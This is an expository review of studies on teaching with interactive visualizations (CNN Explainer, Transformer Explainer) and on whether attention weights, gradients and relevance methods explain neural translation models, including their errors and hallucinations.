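*A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) reviewed 24 experiments, more than 40% of which found no significant effect on learning. It concluded that what students do with a visualization appears to matter more than what it shows them. An experiment, particularly a small one, can miss a real effect, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a clear animation teaches by itself.

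Two experiments by Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko (1999) suggest that students learn more when they predict what an algorithm will do next. Predicting also helped students who used static diagrams, so the animation may not have been essential. An animation can prompt viewers to predict the next step, but a teacher can do the same by showing a printed picture and asking what happens next.

Researchers distinguish several levels of engagement with a visualization, from viewing it to answering questions about it, changing its input, building one and presenting it to others. Studies have linked higher levels to better learning. Readers of Alammar's translation post can play and pause the animations but can't enter their own sentence, so they are mostly viewing. The newer tools below let people change the input to a working network.

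### CNN Explainer

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents a browser tool for learning how a convolutional classifier works. It runs a small trained network that sorts images into ten classes, including pizza, koala and espresso, with 70.8% accuracy. The opening view shows the network's real activations in every channel as a heat map. Clicking a channel starts an animation of a filter sliding over its input, and another click shows the multiplication and addition at one position, with the actual numbers.

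The team observed 16 students, one at a time, by video call. After a five-minute overview of convolutional networks and a three-minute tutorial on the tool, the students explored it freely while thinking aloud. Each session took about 50 minutes and ended with a questionnaire and an interview. Nearly all the average ratings were above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7; the exception was "easy to understand".

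Students rated the animations highest of all the features. Many looked first at the sliding filter but didn't report understanding convolution until they had read the annotations or opened the view with the numbers. Wang and colleagues suspected that the animation helps people check an idea they have already formed, which would fit the earlier results on prediction. They said that testing this would require a controlled experiment.

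The study can't show how much anyone learned, because it had no comparison group and no quiz. The students also had some prior knowledge of convolutional networks, which they rated at 2.06 on average on a scale from 0 to 5.

Some students could follow the calculations without understanding their purpose. One asked why max-pooling takes the largest value rather than the smallest, and said he knew how to compute the layers but not why they were there. He also uploaded a photograph of a pizza with bell peppers, which the network classified as a bell pepper with a probability of 0.71 and a ladybug with 0.2. He guessed that a red dot accounted for the ladybug. The tool could show him activations but couldn't confirm his guess. He could have tested it by painting over the dot and uploading the photograph again.

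### Transformer Explainer

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar tool for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that predicts the next word or part of a word. Users type some text and watch bands representing its vectors flow through the network. They can also change settings such as temperature, a number that divides the scores for the candidate words before the softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a temperature of 0.5 gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Lower temperatures therefore make the output more predictable, which users can see by moving a slider for a few minutes, without working through the formula.

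In a first test with 145 people, 74% preferred the tool to a blog post. However, some didn't know what to look at first, so the team added a 20-page guide in a small text box that points to the relevant parts of the display. They then ran a randomized experiment, which they published in 2026:

1. They recruited people online who wanted to learn about text-generating AI but reported knowing little about it.
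2. They assigned each person at random to the tool, a popular video series, or a blog post on GPT-2, also by Alammar. They cut material from the post and the videos that the lesson didn't need.
3. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes.
4. They then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions on topics that all three resources covered.

The team excluded 38 of the 128 people who started for signs of inattention, such as failing simple questions about the material or spending less than five minutes on it. This left 90 people, 30 in each of the three groups.

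The group with the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, about five out of seven, which was significantly better than the blog and video groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the resources were equally good. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would give p-values of roughly 0.04. The evidence for an overall benefit is reasonable but not overwhelming, and a replication with more people would add a lot to it.

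The results for individual topics are weaker. The tool group did better than the blog group on output probabilities and better than the video group on the overall structure. On attention, its lead over both groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The team corrected for using two comparison groups but apparently not for testing several topics, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance.

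The video group scored lower on the quiz than the people who used the tool, but rated their understanding about as highly. Cho and colleagues suggest that a coherent story can create an illusion of understanding. If so, readers' praise for a well-told explanation such as Alammar's is weak evidence that they could reproduce any of it.

It is less clear which part of the tool helped. Of the 30 people who used it, 26 commented that interactivity was one of its most helpful aspects, but the written guide got the highest rating of any individual feature. The blog and video groups had neither live experiments nor this guide, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. Participants did comparatively poorly on the one component with no interactive display of its own, which suggests that interactivity helped, though that component may be harder to understand.

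The comparison also doesn't measure the value of Alammar's translation post. Cho and colleagues used a later post, on a different model, to represent static text and figures, whereas the translation post relies on animation. Their review of other tools includes TransforLearn, an interactive tutorial on a transformer for translation. It might have made a closer comparison, but it needs a server and isn't available online.

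Participants took the quiz immediately after studying, so nobody knows how much they remembered a week later. The questions covered general principles, such as what multiple attention heads are for and how temperature affects the output. Participants did not have to predict how GPT-2 would continue a particular sentence, unlike people in the Tübingen experiments, who had to predict a channel's response to a new photograph.

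## Attention weights drawn as a table of source and target words

Alammar's post ends with a grid of attention weights from a trained translation model. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced this kind of grid along with attention in 2014. Making one takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights when it translates. Since 2017, researchers have tested how well such a grid explains a model's word choices.

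### How to read the grid

The figure in the 2014 paper has four grids, one per sentence. Each column stands for a word of the English source, and each row for a word of the French translation. The shade of each cell shows one attention weight, from black for 0 to white for 1. The weights in each row add up to 1, but a column can have any total. If the decoder relies on one English word for two French ones, that word's column may add up to nearly 2. If a column is dark all the way down, the decoder hardly used that source position.

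Bahdanau and colleagues describe one of the sentences as arbitrary. They drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Random selection makes the figure better evidence than hand-picked examples would be, although the limits on length and vocabulary exclude long sentences and rare words.

Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal because English and French mostly put words in the same order. The pattern breaks where the orders differ, as in "European Economic Area":

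| | European | Economic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| zone | dark | dark | bright |
| économique | dark | bright | dark |
| européenne | bright | dark | dark |

The model skips two words to reach "Area", then moves back one word at a time.

Another of the paper's examples is "the man", translated as "l'homme". The French article can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun. In the grid, the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man". Bahdanau and colleagues present this as an advantage of soft weights over strict alignment, which would link "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme".

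### What an encoder state contains

The columns are labelled with words, but the weights apply to encoder states, which contain information about other words too. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the encoder's two recurrent networks adds the current word vector x to half of its previous state. For a three-word sentence, the forward network's last state and the backward network's last state are

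```
forward, at word 3:   x_3 + ½ x_2 + ¼ x_1
backward, at word 1:  x_1 + ½ x_2 + ¼ x_3
```

A real network uses trained matrices and can learn to retain some words for longer than others, but its states mix words in the same way, and nearby words usually contribute the most.

In the "l'homme" example, the backward network processes "man" just before "the", so the encoder state for "the" already has information about the noun. The grid shows that the model drew on both positions, but the state for "the" alone might have been enough to choose "l'".

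A model can translate well even when the bright cells in its attention table are in the wrong columns. Training penalizes wrong output words, but it doesn't require the decoder to get information about a source word from that word's own position. If the state at a neighbouring position contains enough information about the word, the decoder can learn to use that state instead.

### Attention compared with word alignment

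Word alignment programs are older than neural translation. Li explains that GIZA++, the best known, learns from a large collection of translated sentences without any labelled alignments. In the simplest model, all alignments start equally likely. The program estimates from them how often each source word goes with each target word, uses these estimates to improve the alignments, and repeats both steps.

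Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, used two scores to compare attention weights with word alignments from the program fast-align. The match score is the share of target words whose highest attention weight falls on the source word that fast-align links to them. The probability mass score is the average attention weight on the linked source words. If fast-align links a target word to the second of three source words and the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the target word counts as a match and adds a weight of 0.5 to the average.

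| Translation direction | Match | Probability mass |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In the example grid from the German-to-English system, all the bright cells appear to be one position off. Someone who knew no German couldn't tell this from the grid. The system translated well, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. Encoder states mix words, which explains how a system can work this way, but not why this one did and the English-to-German one didn't. Koehn and Knowles called the system an outlier, but they had seen equally large divergences under other training conditions.

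The other five systems agree with fast-align about three quarters of the time. Fast-align makes mistakes too, so some of the disagreements may be its fault. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, avoided this problem by using 508 German–English sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. They measured the alignment error rate, which compares a set of proposed links A with the links that annotators marked as sure, S, and with all the links they marked as sure or possible, P:

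```
AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)
```

For example, suppose annotators marked eight sure links and no others, and a system proposes ten links, six of them correct. Its error rate is 1 − (6 + 6) / (10 + 8), or about 0.33.

Taking the source word with the highest weight as the proposed link, Ghader and Monz found an error rate of 0.60 for a simple form of attention and 0.37 for one that also takes the previous attention step into account. GIZA++ had 0.31. The second form also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.2 against 23.9 on the same sentences. This might suggest that attention should follow the alignment as closely as possible, but the results for different kinds of words don't support that:

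| Kind of target word | Weight on aligned source words | Weight on other words |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 73% | 27% |
| Nouns | 68% | 32% |
| Adjectives | 66% | 34% |
| Verbs | 49% | 51% |
| Pronouns | 45% | 55% |
| Particles | 36% | 64% |
| All words | 54% | 46% |

Attention differed from the alignment much more for verbs than for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs more accurately. Of the attention weight for verbs that went to other words, 16% went to adverbs (including negation) and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. These words plausibly help the model translate the verb. In the German sentence "Er hat das Haus gekauft" ("He bought the house"), for example, the English verb depends on both the auxiliary "hat" and the participle "gekauft", which are separated by "das Haus".

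For verbs, Ghader and Monz found only a low correlation between attention departing from the alignment and the model predicting the wrong word. They took this to confirm that verbs need attention to other words. But a low correlation shows only that such attention does little harm. Showing that verbs need it would require blocking it and checking whether the translations got worse.

Punctuation marks also got a large share of the stray weight, 14% for verbs and 16% for nouns. A comma itself is little help in translating a noun, but the encoder in this experiment ran only forwards, so its state at a comma had already taken in the preceding clause. The decoder may have used that state as a summary.

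### The dispute over explanation

A grid of attention weights can match a bilingual person's alignment and still explain the model's choices poorly. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have changed the output. They mostly studied text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and did not test translation.

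For the first question, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. They found no consistent correlation, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For the second, they shuffled the weights and also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same. They often found such weights. They argued that if two very different heat maps go with the same answer, it is hard to claim that either explains it.

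Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this procedure detached the weights from the network that computes them. The search could choose new weights for each review separately, whereas a real model must compute all its weights with one set of parameters. They also argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation". *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports their finding that adversarial weights performed less reliably than learned ones.

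The argument from alternative weights also assumes that an answer has only one sufficient reason. One review in this debate contains the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", and either "brilliant" or "moving" alone might be enough for a classifier to label the review positive. Two heat maps that each highlight one of these words would then both show something true about the model.

### Changing the weights in a translation model

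*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argues that attention works differently in translation than in classifying a single text. A single-text classifier always scores positions against the same trained vector, so attention acts like a gate that lets only some words through. A translation model scores the source positions against the decoder's hidden state, so the weights change with each word it produces.

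Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned weights in both kinds of model. The table shows how much accuracy changed for film reviews, where the original model scored 90.7%, and how much BLEU changed for English–German image captions, where the original model scored 31.3.

| Change to the weights | Film reviews | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| All equal, in training and use | −0.8 | −10.4 |
| All equal, in use only | −6.3 | −29.4 |
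| Shuffled, in use only | −5.1 | −29.7 |

Shuffling the attention weights left the classifier mostly intact but destroyed the translations, so Jain and Wallace's results for text classification don't carry over directly to translation. But this experiment shows only that a translation model needs its attention mechanism, through which the decoder receives the encoder's states. Shuffling the weights would ruin the output even if a grid of them explained very little. Errors also accumulate, since each wrong word becomes input for the next step.

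A more precise test changes the weights for one word at a time. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with a recurrent German-to-English model. At each step they kept the preceding words fixed, altered the weights for that step only, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. They separated function words, such as "the" and "is", from content words. The percentages are the shares of words that stayed the same:

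| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, so that another position has the highest weight | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Highest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three changes preserves the word | 68% | 21% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the position with the highest weight kept | 71% | 83% |
| Highest weight kept, the others made equal | 86% | 86% |

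Function words made up 68% of the output, so at least one of the first three changes preserved about half of all the words. Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention weights alone can't reliably explain a translation. They tried only three kinds of alternative, so the true share of words with a contradictory heat map is probably higher.

For content words, though, the same table is fairly good evidence in favour of the grid. Removing the highest weight changed 85% of them, and keeping only that position preserved 83%. The brightest cell in a content word's row therefore usually marks a state that the model needed and that was nearly sufficient. Many of the exceptions look like parts of set phrases. "Course" stayed the same after at least one of the three changes in 87% of cases and "states" in 73%, probably because the decoder had just written "of" or "United".

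Function words depend more on the preceding words of the translation, which the grid doesn't show. The end-of-sentence marker is the extreme case and survived 94% of the time, so the last row of the grid is a poor place to look for the reason a translation breaks off too early.

The paper opens with a German sentence about making some material accessible to everyone, which ends in "für alle verfügbar machen". When the model writes "accessible", most of the weight is on "verfügbar". Moradi and colleagues then gave "verfügbar" no weight and put most of it on "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still wrote "accessible". They present this as two contradictory explanations of one decision. But "alle" comes directly before "verfügbar", and the encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so its state at "alle" also contained information from "verfügbar". Both sets of weights may therefore have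 given the decoder the same word. The example is good evidence against treating a column of the table as a word, but it is weak evidence that "verfügbar" didn't matter.

### Many heads and many layers

The recurrent models have one grid per sentence, but a transformer has many. The standard version from 2017 has six decoder layers with eight heads each. A head is a separate copy of the attention calculation with its own trained matrices. One translated sentence therefore has 48 grids of target words against source words, and another 96 for attention within the source and within the translation. A display has to show all of them, a selection, or an average.

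Averaging attention weights across heads gives poor word alignments. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, averaged every head in every layer of a German-to-English transformer and got an alignment error rate of 66.5%, against 28.4% for fast-align. In their example sentence, most of the weight was on the final full stop. An average counts all heads equally, so if only a few heads follow the alignment, the others can obscure it.

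A table with sharply concentrated attention weights isn't necessarily accurate, though a viewer could easily read its few bright cells as confidence. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) compared three types of translation model in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. The transformer's attention, averaged over the heads of the last layer, was the most concentrated and agreed least with human alignments.

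The weight is also only part of what a head computes, because each head multiplies the encoder's state by a trained matrix before adding it to the mixture. A position with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A position with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, so the darker cell, which has the lower weight, contributes five times as much.

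### Alignments from gradients

Ding and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which also affects recurrent models. The model computes the attention weights before it chooses the next word, so the weights are the same whichever word it chooses, even if the candidates translate different source words.

They used gradients instead, because a gradient belongs to a particular output word. With x_j for the vector of source word j and p for the probability of the target word, the score is

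```
ψ_j = x_j · ∂p/∂x_j
```

A plain gradient can be misleading where the function is flat or very uneven, so they averaged the score over 30 copies of the sentence with random noise added to the word vectors. Integrated gradients average along a path for a similar reason. The table gives alignment error rates for German to English:

| Model | Attention | Gradient score | Gradient score, averaged |
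|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5% | 33.1% | 27.3% |
| Recurrent | 42.8% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| Transformer | 53.4% | 77.7% | 36.4% |

Fast-align scored 28.4% on these sentences and GIZA++ scored 21.0%. The models had therefore learned much more about which words correspond than their attention weights showed. Averaging made the largest difference for the transformer, though Ding and colleagues had chosen the amount of noise using that model and 30 of the test sentences.

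Keeping the sign of the score also helped. In one sentence, the German word "nur" ("only") had no counterpart in the English translation, but an earlier method based on absolute values marked it as important for "should". The signed score was strongly negative, meaning that "nur" made "should" less likely rather than being translated as it.

That example also shows why the alignment error rate is an imperfect test of an explanation. A method scores better when it agrees with bilingual annotators, even where the model relied on something else. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for gradient methods because alignments are ambiguous. They suggest tasks with clearer answers, such as checking whether a verb agrees with its subject.

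### An added alignment layer

Zenkel and colleagues instead added a single-head attention layer on top of the transformer's decoder, designed to have weights that are easy to interpret. They trained this layer to predict the next word and left the rest of the model unchanged. The new layer lacks the shortcut that lets the decoder's own state bypass attention in an ordinary layer, so it has to predict the word from a weighted mixture of source information. This encourages it to put weight on the source words that matter for the target word.

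The error rate for German to English fell from 66.5% to 31.5%. To take the target word into account, the team then adjusted the attention weights directly by gradient ascent to raise the probability of the word in the known translation. They compare this with feature visualization. Three steps reduced the error to 26.6%, and combining both translation directions brought it down to 21.2%, about the same as GIZA++.

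Starting from random weights instead gave an error rate of 65.9%, and different random starts led to different grids. Searching for weights that predict the right word therefore doesn't lead to one natural alignment, which fits Jain and Wallace's argument about alternative weights.

The new layer is useful for practical tasks, such as carrying bold type over from a source document to its translation. It has an obvious weakness as an explanation, because the translation model doesn't use the layer to choose its words. The layer's grid shows where the information needed to predict a word can be found, but the original decoder may have got that information elsewhere.

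### Following contributions through the whole model

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, present a method called ALTI+ that works with the transformer's own calculations. It splits the output vector y of each attention block into a sum of vectors t_j, one per input, and gives input j a larger share the closer t_j is to y:

```
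c_j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − t_j‖) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − t_k‖)
```

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of t_1 = (2, 1) and t_2 = (1, 0), the numerators are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Because the vectors include each head's trained matrices, a large weight on a very short vector contributes little.

ALTI+ then multiplies these shares along each path through the layers and adds up all the paths from a source word to the output. For example, if a source word contributes 0.4 to an encoder state and that state contributes 0.5 to the decoder, this path counts for 0.2. In the fifth decoder layer of a German-to-English transformer, the shares had an alignment error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for the attention weights.

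The calculation also measures how much of a state comes from the word at the same position. In the last encoder layer of that model, the share was only 41%, and in a multilingual model with twelve encoder layers it was just over 47%. More than half of what a column of the grid represents therefore comes from other words in the sentence.

Ferrando and colleagues also offer an explanation for the weight on final punctuation. A head's weights always add up to 1, so it can't give every source word zero weight. When it puts its weight on a full stop or the end-of-sentence marker, which contribute little, information from the words already translated passes through almost unchanged. A bright column at the end of the grid can therefore mean that the model was barely using the source at those steps.

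Each row of an ordinary attention grid adds up to 1 however little the source matters, so the grid can't show that a model has stopped relying on the source. Koehn and Knowles trained a system on translations of the Koran and gave it the German for "Look around you." It produced "Take heed of your own souls." The rows of an attention grid for that sentence would still add up to 1, as if every word came from the source. ALTI+ can reveal the problem because it divides each prediction between the source and the preceding words of the translation. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), Dale and colleagues used scores based on ALTI+ in 2023 to detect and reduce such hallucinations.

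ALTI+ still simplifies the model by leaving out the decoder's feedforward layers, which transform each vector between attention steps. Using absolute values to measure closeness is also one choice among several. Ferrando and colleagues warn that an explanation can be faithful without looking like a human alignment, and can look like one without being faithful.

### Translation by a language model

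Large language models now also translate, and most have no separate encoder. They process the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far as one sequence, and every attention head spreads its weight over all of it. One can still make a table from the rows for translated words and the columns for source words, but its rows no longer add up to 1, and there may be hundreds or thousands of heads to choose from.

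*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a reason for caution about averaging these heads, though it did not study translation. It tested a language model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, the average attention weight on the word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, which does not directly indicate how the model uses the information. Averaging over heads and layers could also hide a few heads that behaved differently when the model failed.

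## Tracing a translation error through the model

An attention grid shows only one step in calculating each word. A translation can also go wrong in the encoder, in the decoder's hidden state, in the choice of the next word, or in the search over partial translations. In 2017 and 2018, two research groups published systems for finding which step produced a wrong word.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

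Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method from image classification called layer-wise relevance propagation. (This is Yanzhuo Ding, not the Ding who compared gradient scores with word alignments in 2019.) The method starts with the value of one unit and divides it among the unit's inputs, according to how much each added to the sum. It then divides each of these shares among the inputs one layer further back, and continues until it reaches the word vectors. For an input u that feeds into a unit z with weight W_uz, the rule is

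```
share(u, z)  = W_uz · u / Σ_u′ W_u′z · u′
relevance(u) = Σ_z share(u, z) · relevance(z)
```

Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and 1. The products are 3 and 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If the unit has a relevance of 4, its inputs get 3 and 1. A plain gradient would give them 1.5 and 1, because it doesn't depend on the size of the inputs.

The shares become extreme when the products nearly cancel. Products of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, which makes the shares 30 and −29. Some units in this translation model pass their sum through a function that turns 0.1 into about 0.525, and the rule leaves that function out. Splitting a relevance of 0.525 according to these shares gives the inputs about 15.7 and −15.2, both far larger in magnitude than the unit's own relevance. Another version of the rule, which counts only positive products, would give all the relevance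 to the first input. This keeps the numbers moderate but hides evidence against a word.

The model also multiplies some units together. In those cases, Ding and colleagues split the relevance between the factors in proportion to their size. If 0.9 is multiplied by 0.1, the 0.9 gets 90% of the relevance, although halving either factor would halve the result.

Adding up the relevance over a vector gives one score per word. Ding and colleagues computed these scores for the encoder's states, the context vector, the decoder's hidden state and the vector of the word the decoder produces. For the last two, the scores also cover the preceding words of the translation, which an attention grid leaves out. But the totals depend partly on arbitrary details. Reversing the sign of a hidden unit, along with the weights into and out of it, can change that unit's part of the total without changing any translation.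 Sundararajan and colleagues raised this kind of objection to the method.

### Five kinds of error

Ding and colleagues trained Bahdanau's model on 1.25 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences and examined five kinds of error in its translations:

| Error | Example | Source word that attention favoured | Words with high relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted word | "zhong" (the house) | "zhong" | End-of-sentence marker, "senate" |
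| Repeated word | "history", four times | Not reported | The source words for "American" and "history", and the preceding "the" |
| Unrelated word | "forge" | "kuadaxiyang" (transatlantic) | Several source and target words |
| Lost negation | "bu" (not) | "bu" | "bu" |
| Extra word | "democratic" | "xinren" (confidence) | End-of-sentence marker, earlier target words |

The omission is the clearest example of what relevance scores can add to attention. In the source sentence, Pakistan's president wins votes of confidence in the senate and the house, but the translation stops after "senate". At that step, attention correctly favoured "zhong", so the attention grid doesn't show that the model was about to stop. However, the end-of-sentence marker has a higher relevance score than "zhong" for the context vector, and the marker and "senate" have the highest scores for the output word. Ding and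 colleagues concluded that attention alone was not enough to analyse the error.

Encoder states mix words, so some of the end marker's relevance may have passed through the state at "zhong", which attention favoured.

In the negation example, relevance added little because both methods pointed to "bu", but the model wrote "about" instead of a negative word. Ding and colleagues suggested that the preceding words "will talk" influenced the choice more.

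The five examples come from only four sentences. Ding and colleagues observed that unrelated words were more likely when many words had high relevance, but they gave no counts, so a reader can't tell how often the same pattern accompanies a correct word. They also didn't test their explanations by changing the model's calculation, for example by reducing the influence of the end marker to see whether "house" came back.

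### Five stages on one screen

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *SEQ2SEQ-VIS*, present an interactive tool for people who build translation models. It separates translation into five stages and has a display for each:

| Stage | Display |
|---|---|
| Encoding the source | Training sentences with similar encoder states |
| Decoding | Training sentences with similar decoder states |
| Attention | Lines between source and target words, wider for larger weights |
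| Prediction | The most likely next words, with bars for their probabilities |
| Search | A tree of the partial translations that the search kept |

The first two stages produce only hidden states, which people can't interpret directly, so the tool compares them with stored states from 50,000 training sentences. For each state in a new translation, it finds the 20 most similar stored states and lists the sentences they came from, with the matching word in red. Users can move the highlighting forward one word to see what came next in each sentence. The tool also plots the states in two dimensions, using t-SNE or another projection that can distort distances. Strobelt and colleagues had tried drawing the hidden states as line charts above the words, but the experts they consulted found the charts too noisy.

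A model that converts dates to a standard format shows how the list of similar training examples works, and it is a good check because the correct answer is obvious. After the letters "Ma", the month could be March or May, and the examples are split almost equally between the two.

The search for similar states ranks them by dot product, so if the stored vectors differ in length, it may rank a long vector above a closer one. For example, the state (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 with (3, 3) but only 0.9 with (0.9, 0.1), which is much closer to it.

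### The missing word "dark"

In their main example, Strobelt and colleagues follow an imagined developer whose model has mistranslated a German sentence. The sentence is about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model wrote "when it gets to the streets", leaving out "dunkel" ("dark"). The developer checks one stage at a time:

1. **Encoding.** Most training sentences with a similar state use "dunkel" or a related word in the same sense, so the encoder seems to have handled it correctly.
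2. **Decoding.** The states at "gets" and "streets" resemble states that came before "dark", "darker" or "darkness" in training sentences.
3. **Attention.** After "gets", the model puts a large weight on "dunkel".
4. **Prediction.** "To" has a slightly higher probability than "dark".
5. **Search.** No partial translation containing "dark" appears in the search tree.

The developer then clicks "dark" in the list of candidates. This forces the model to use the word and complete the sentence from there, and the result is correct. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search probably kept too few partial translations.

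Strobelt and colleagues didn't run a wider search to confirm this. It would help only if the full sentence with "dark" had a higher probability than the one the model produced. They say it does, but don't give the two probabilities. Suppose "to" has a probability of 0.40 and "dark" 0.38, and the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.5 after "to" but only 0.4 after "dark". The totals are then 0.20 and about 0.15. A wider search would still return the wrong translation, and the error would come from the model's probabilities.

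Strobelt and colleagues tested early prototypes for usability in meetings between machine learning and visualization experts. Their published evidence for the finished tool consists of their own worked examples and the more than 5,500 page views and 156 GitHub stars it had two months after release. Neither they nor Ding and colleagues measured whether other people could find errors faster or more accurately with their systems.

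### What similar states and edits can establish

A list of similar training sentences gives evidence about what a hidden state contains, but the model may use only a small part of the state. For example, if the score for "dark" is 100 times the third number in a state, the nearly identical states (5, 5, 0.1) and (5, 5, −0.1) give it scores of 10 and −10. All 20 similar states could therefore favour "dark" even if the state being examined doesn't.

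Similar training sentences didn't necessarily cause the model's mistake. To show that they did, a researcher would have to retrain the model without them and check whether the mistake disappeared.

Changing part of the calculation gives stronger evidence than looking for similarities. Users of Seq2Seq-Vis can replace a source word, overwrite the attention weights for a target word, type a different beginning for the translation, or choose another candidate. The tool then translates again and shows the old and new translations together. If changing only one part changes the output, the output must depend on that part. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models, calls such interventions the "gold standard" for locating the components behind a behaviour.

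However, an edit can correct a translation without showing where the error began. Forcing the model to output "dark" might have worked even if the encoder had lost "dunkel", because "in the streets" naturally follows "when it gets dark". A wider search would test the search stage better, because it would leave the model's probabilities unchanged and not supply the missing word. Replacing only the encoder's state for "dunkel" with a state from a correctly translated sentence would test the encoder. Either test would be more convincing if similar changes elsewhere had no effect.

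*Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) applies the same logic to models that write out their reasoning before translating. The researchers alter an error in the written reasoning, for example by removing it, and have the model translate again. Three of their six kinds of edit use the correct translation as a guide so, like forcing "dark", they could improve the result regardless of what caused the original mistake.

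### Translations unrelated to the source

Much of the later work concerns hallucinations, which are translations partly or wholly unrelated to the source. A model may hallucinate when it relies too little on the source sentence. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* using ALTI+, which measures how much each prediction depends on the source and how much on the words already translated.

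They used 3,415 German-to-English translations that earlier researchers had selected as suspicious and professional annotators had labelled, 323 of them as hallucinations. For each detector, they chose the threshold that caught 90% of the hallucinations and measured its precision, the share of flagged translations that really were hallucinations:

| Detector | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully unrelated translations only |
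|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability for its translation | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Share of the prediction due to the source (ALTI+) | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| A separate model that compares the two sentences | 25.9% | 70.3% |

Low reliance on the source was therefore a good sign that a translation was fully unrelated to it, but it didn't help detect hallucinations in general, which include repetitive and partly correct translations. The separate model was better at detecting both, but researchers can't use it to find what went wrong inside the translation model.

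Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, using relevance propagation on transformers. They made an English-to-Chinese model hallucinate by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting an extra one, and compared 2,200 hallucinations with the normal translations of the same sentences. The source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the normal translations, but the pattern of contributions differed, with the hallucinating model drawing on the same few source words at every step.

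The two studies used different languages and attribution methods, and Xu and colleagues induced hallucinations artificially. Any of these differences could explain why the studies disagree about the source's total contribution.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognize the static pattern and tested it on natural hallucinations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen translation that isn't one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The classifier scored 0.91 for German to English and 0.97 for English to Chinese. A version that used attention weights instead of relevance scored 0.70 and 0.69. This is much better evidence for relevance over attention than the five examples from 2017, although it concerns detecting bad translations, not explaining them.

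Hallucinations made up 45% of one test set and 27% of the other, far more than in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues also tried the classifier on 10,000 news sentences, and 9 of the 20 translations it rated most suspicious were hallucinations. At that rate, the classifier is useful for choosing which translations to check by hand, but not for rejecting them automatically.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) looked for the signal in each of a transformer's six decoder layers, using the same German-to-English collection as Dale and colleagues. It measured how far the attention weights would have to move along the sentence to become evenly spread. Hallucinations had more concentrated attention on average (0.296, against 0.249 for correct translations), and their attention moved less from one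 word to the next. This agrees with the static pattern that Xu and colleagues found, although the 2026 paper's background section describes low concentration as the warning sign.

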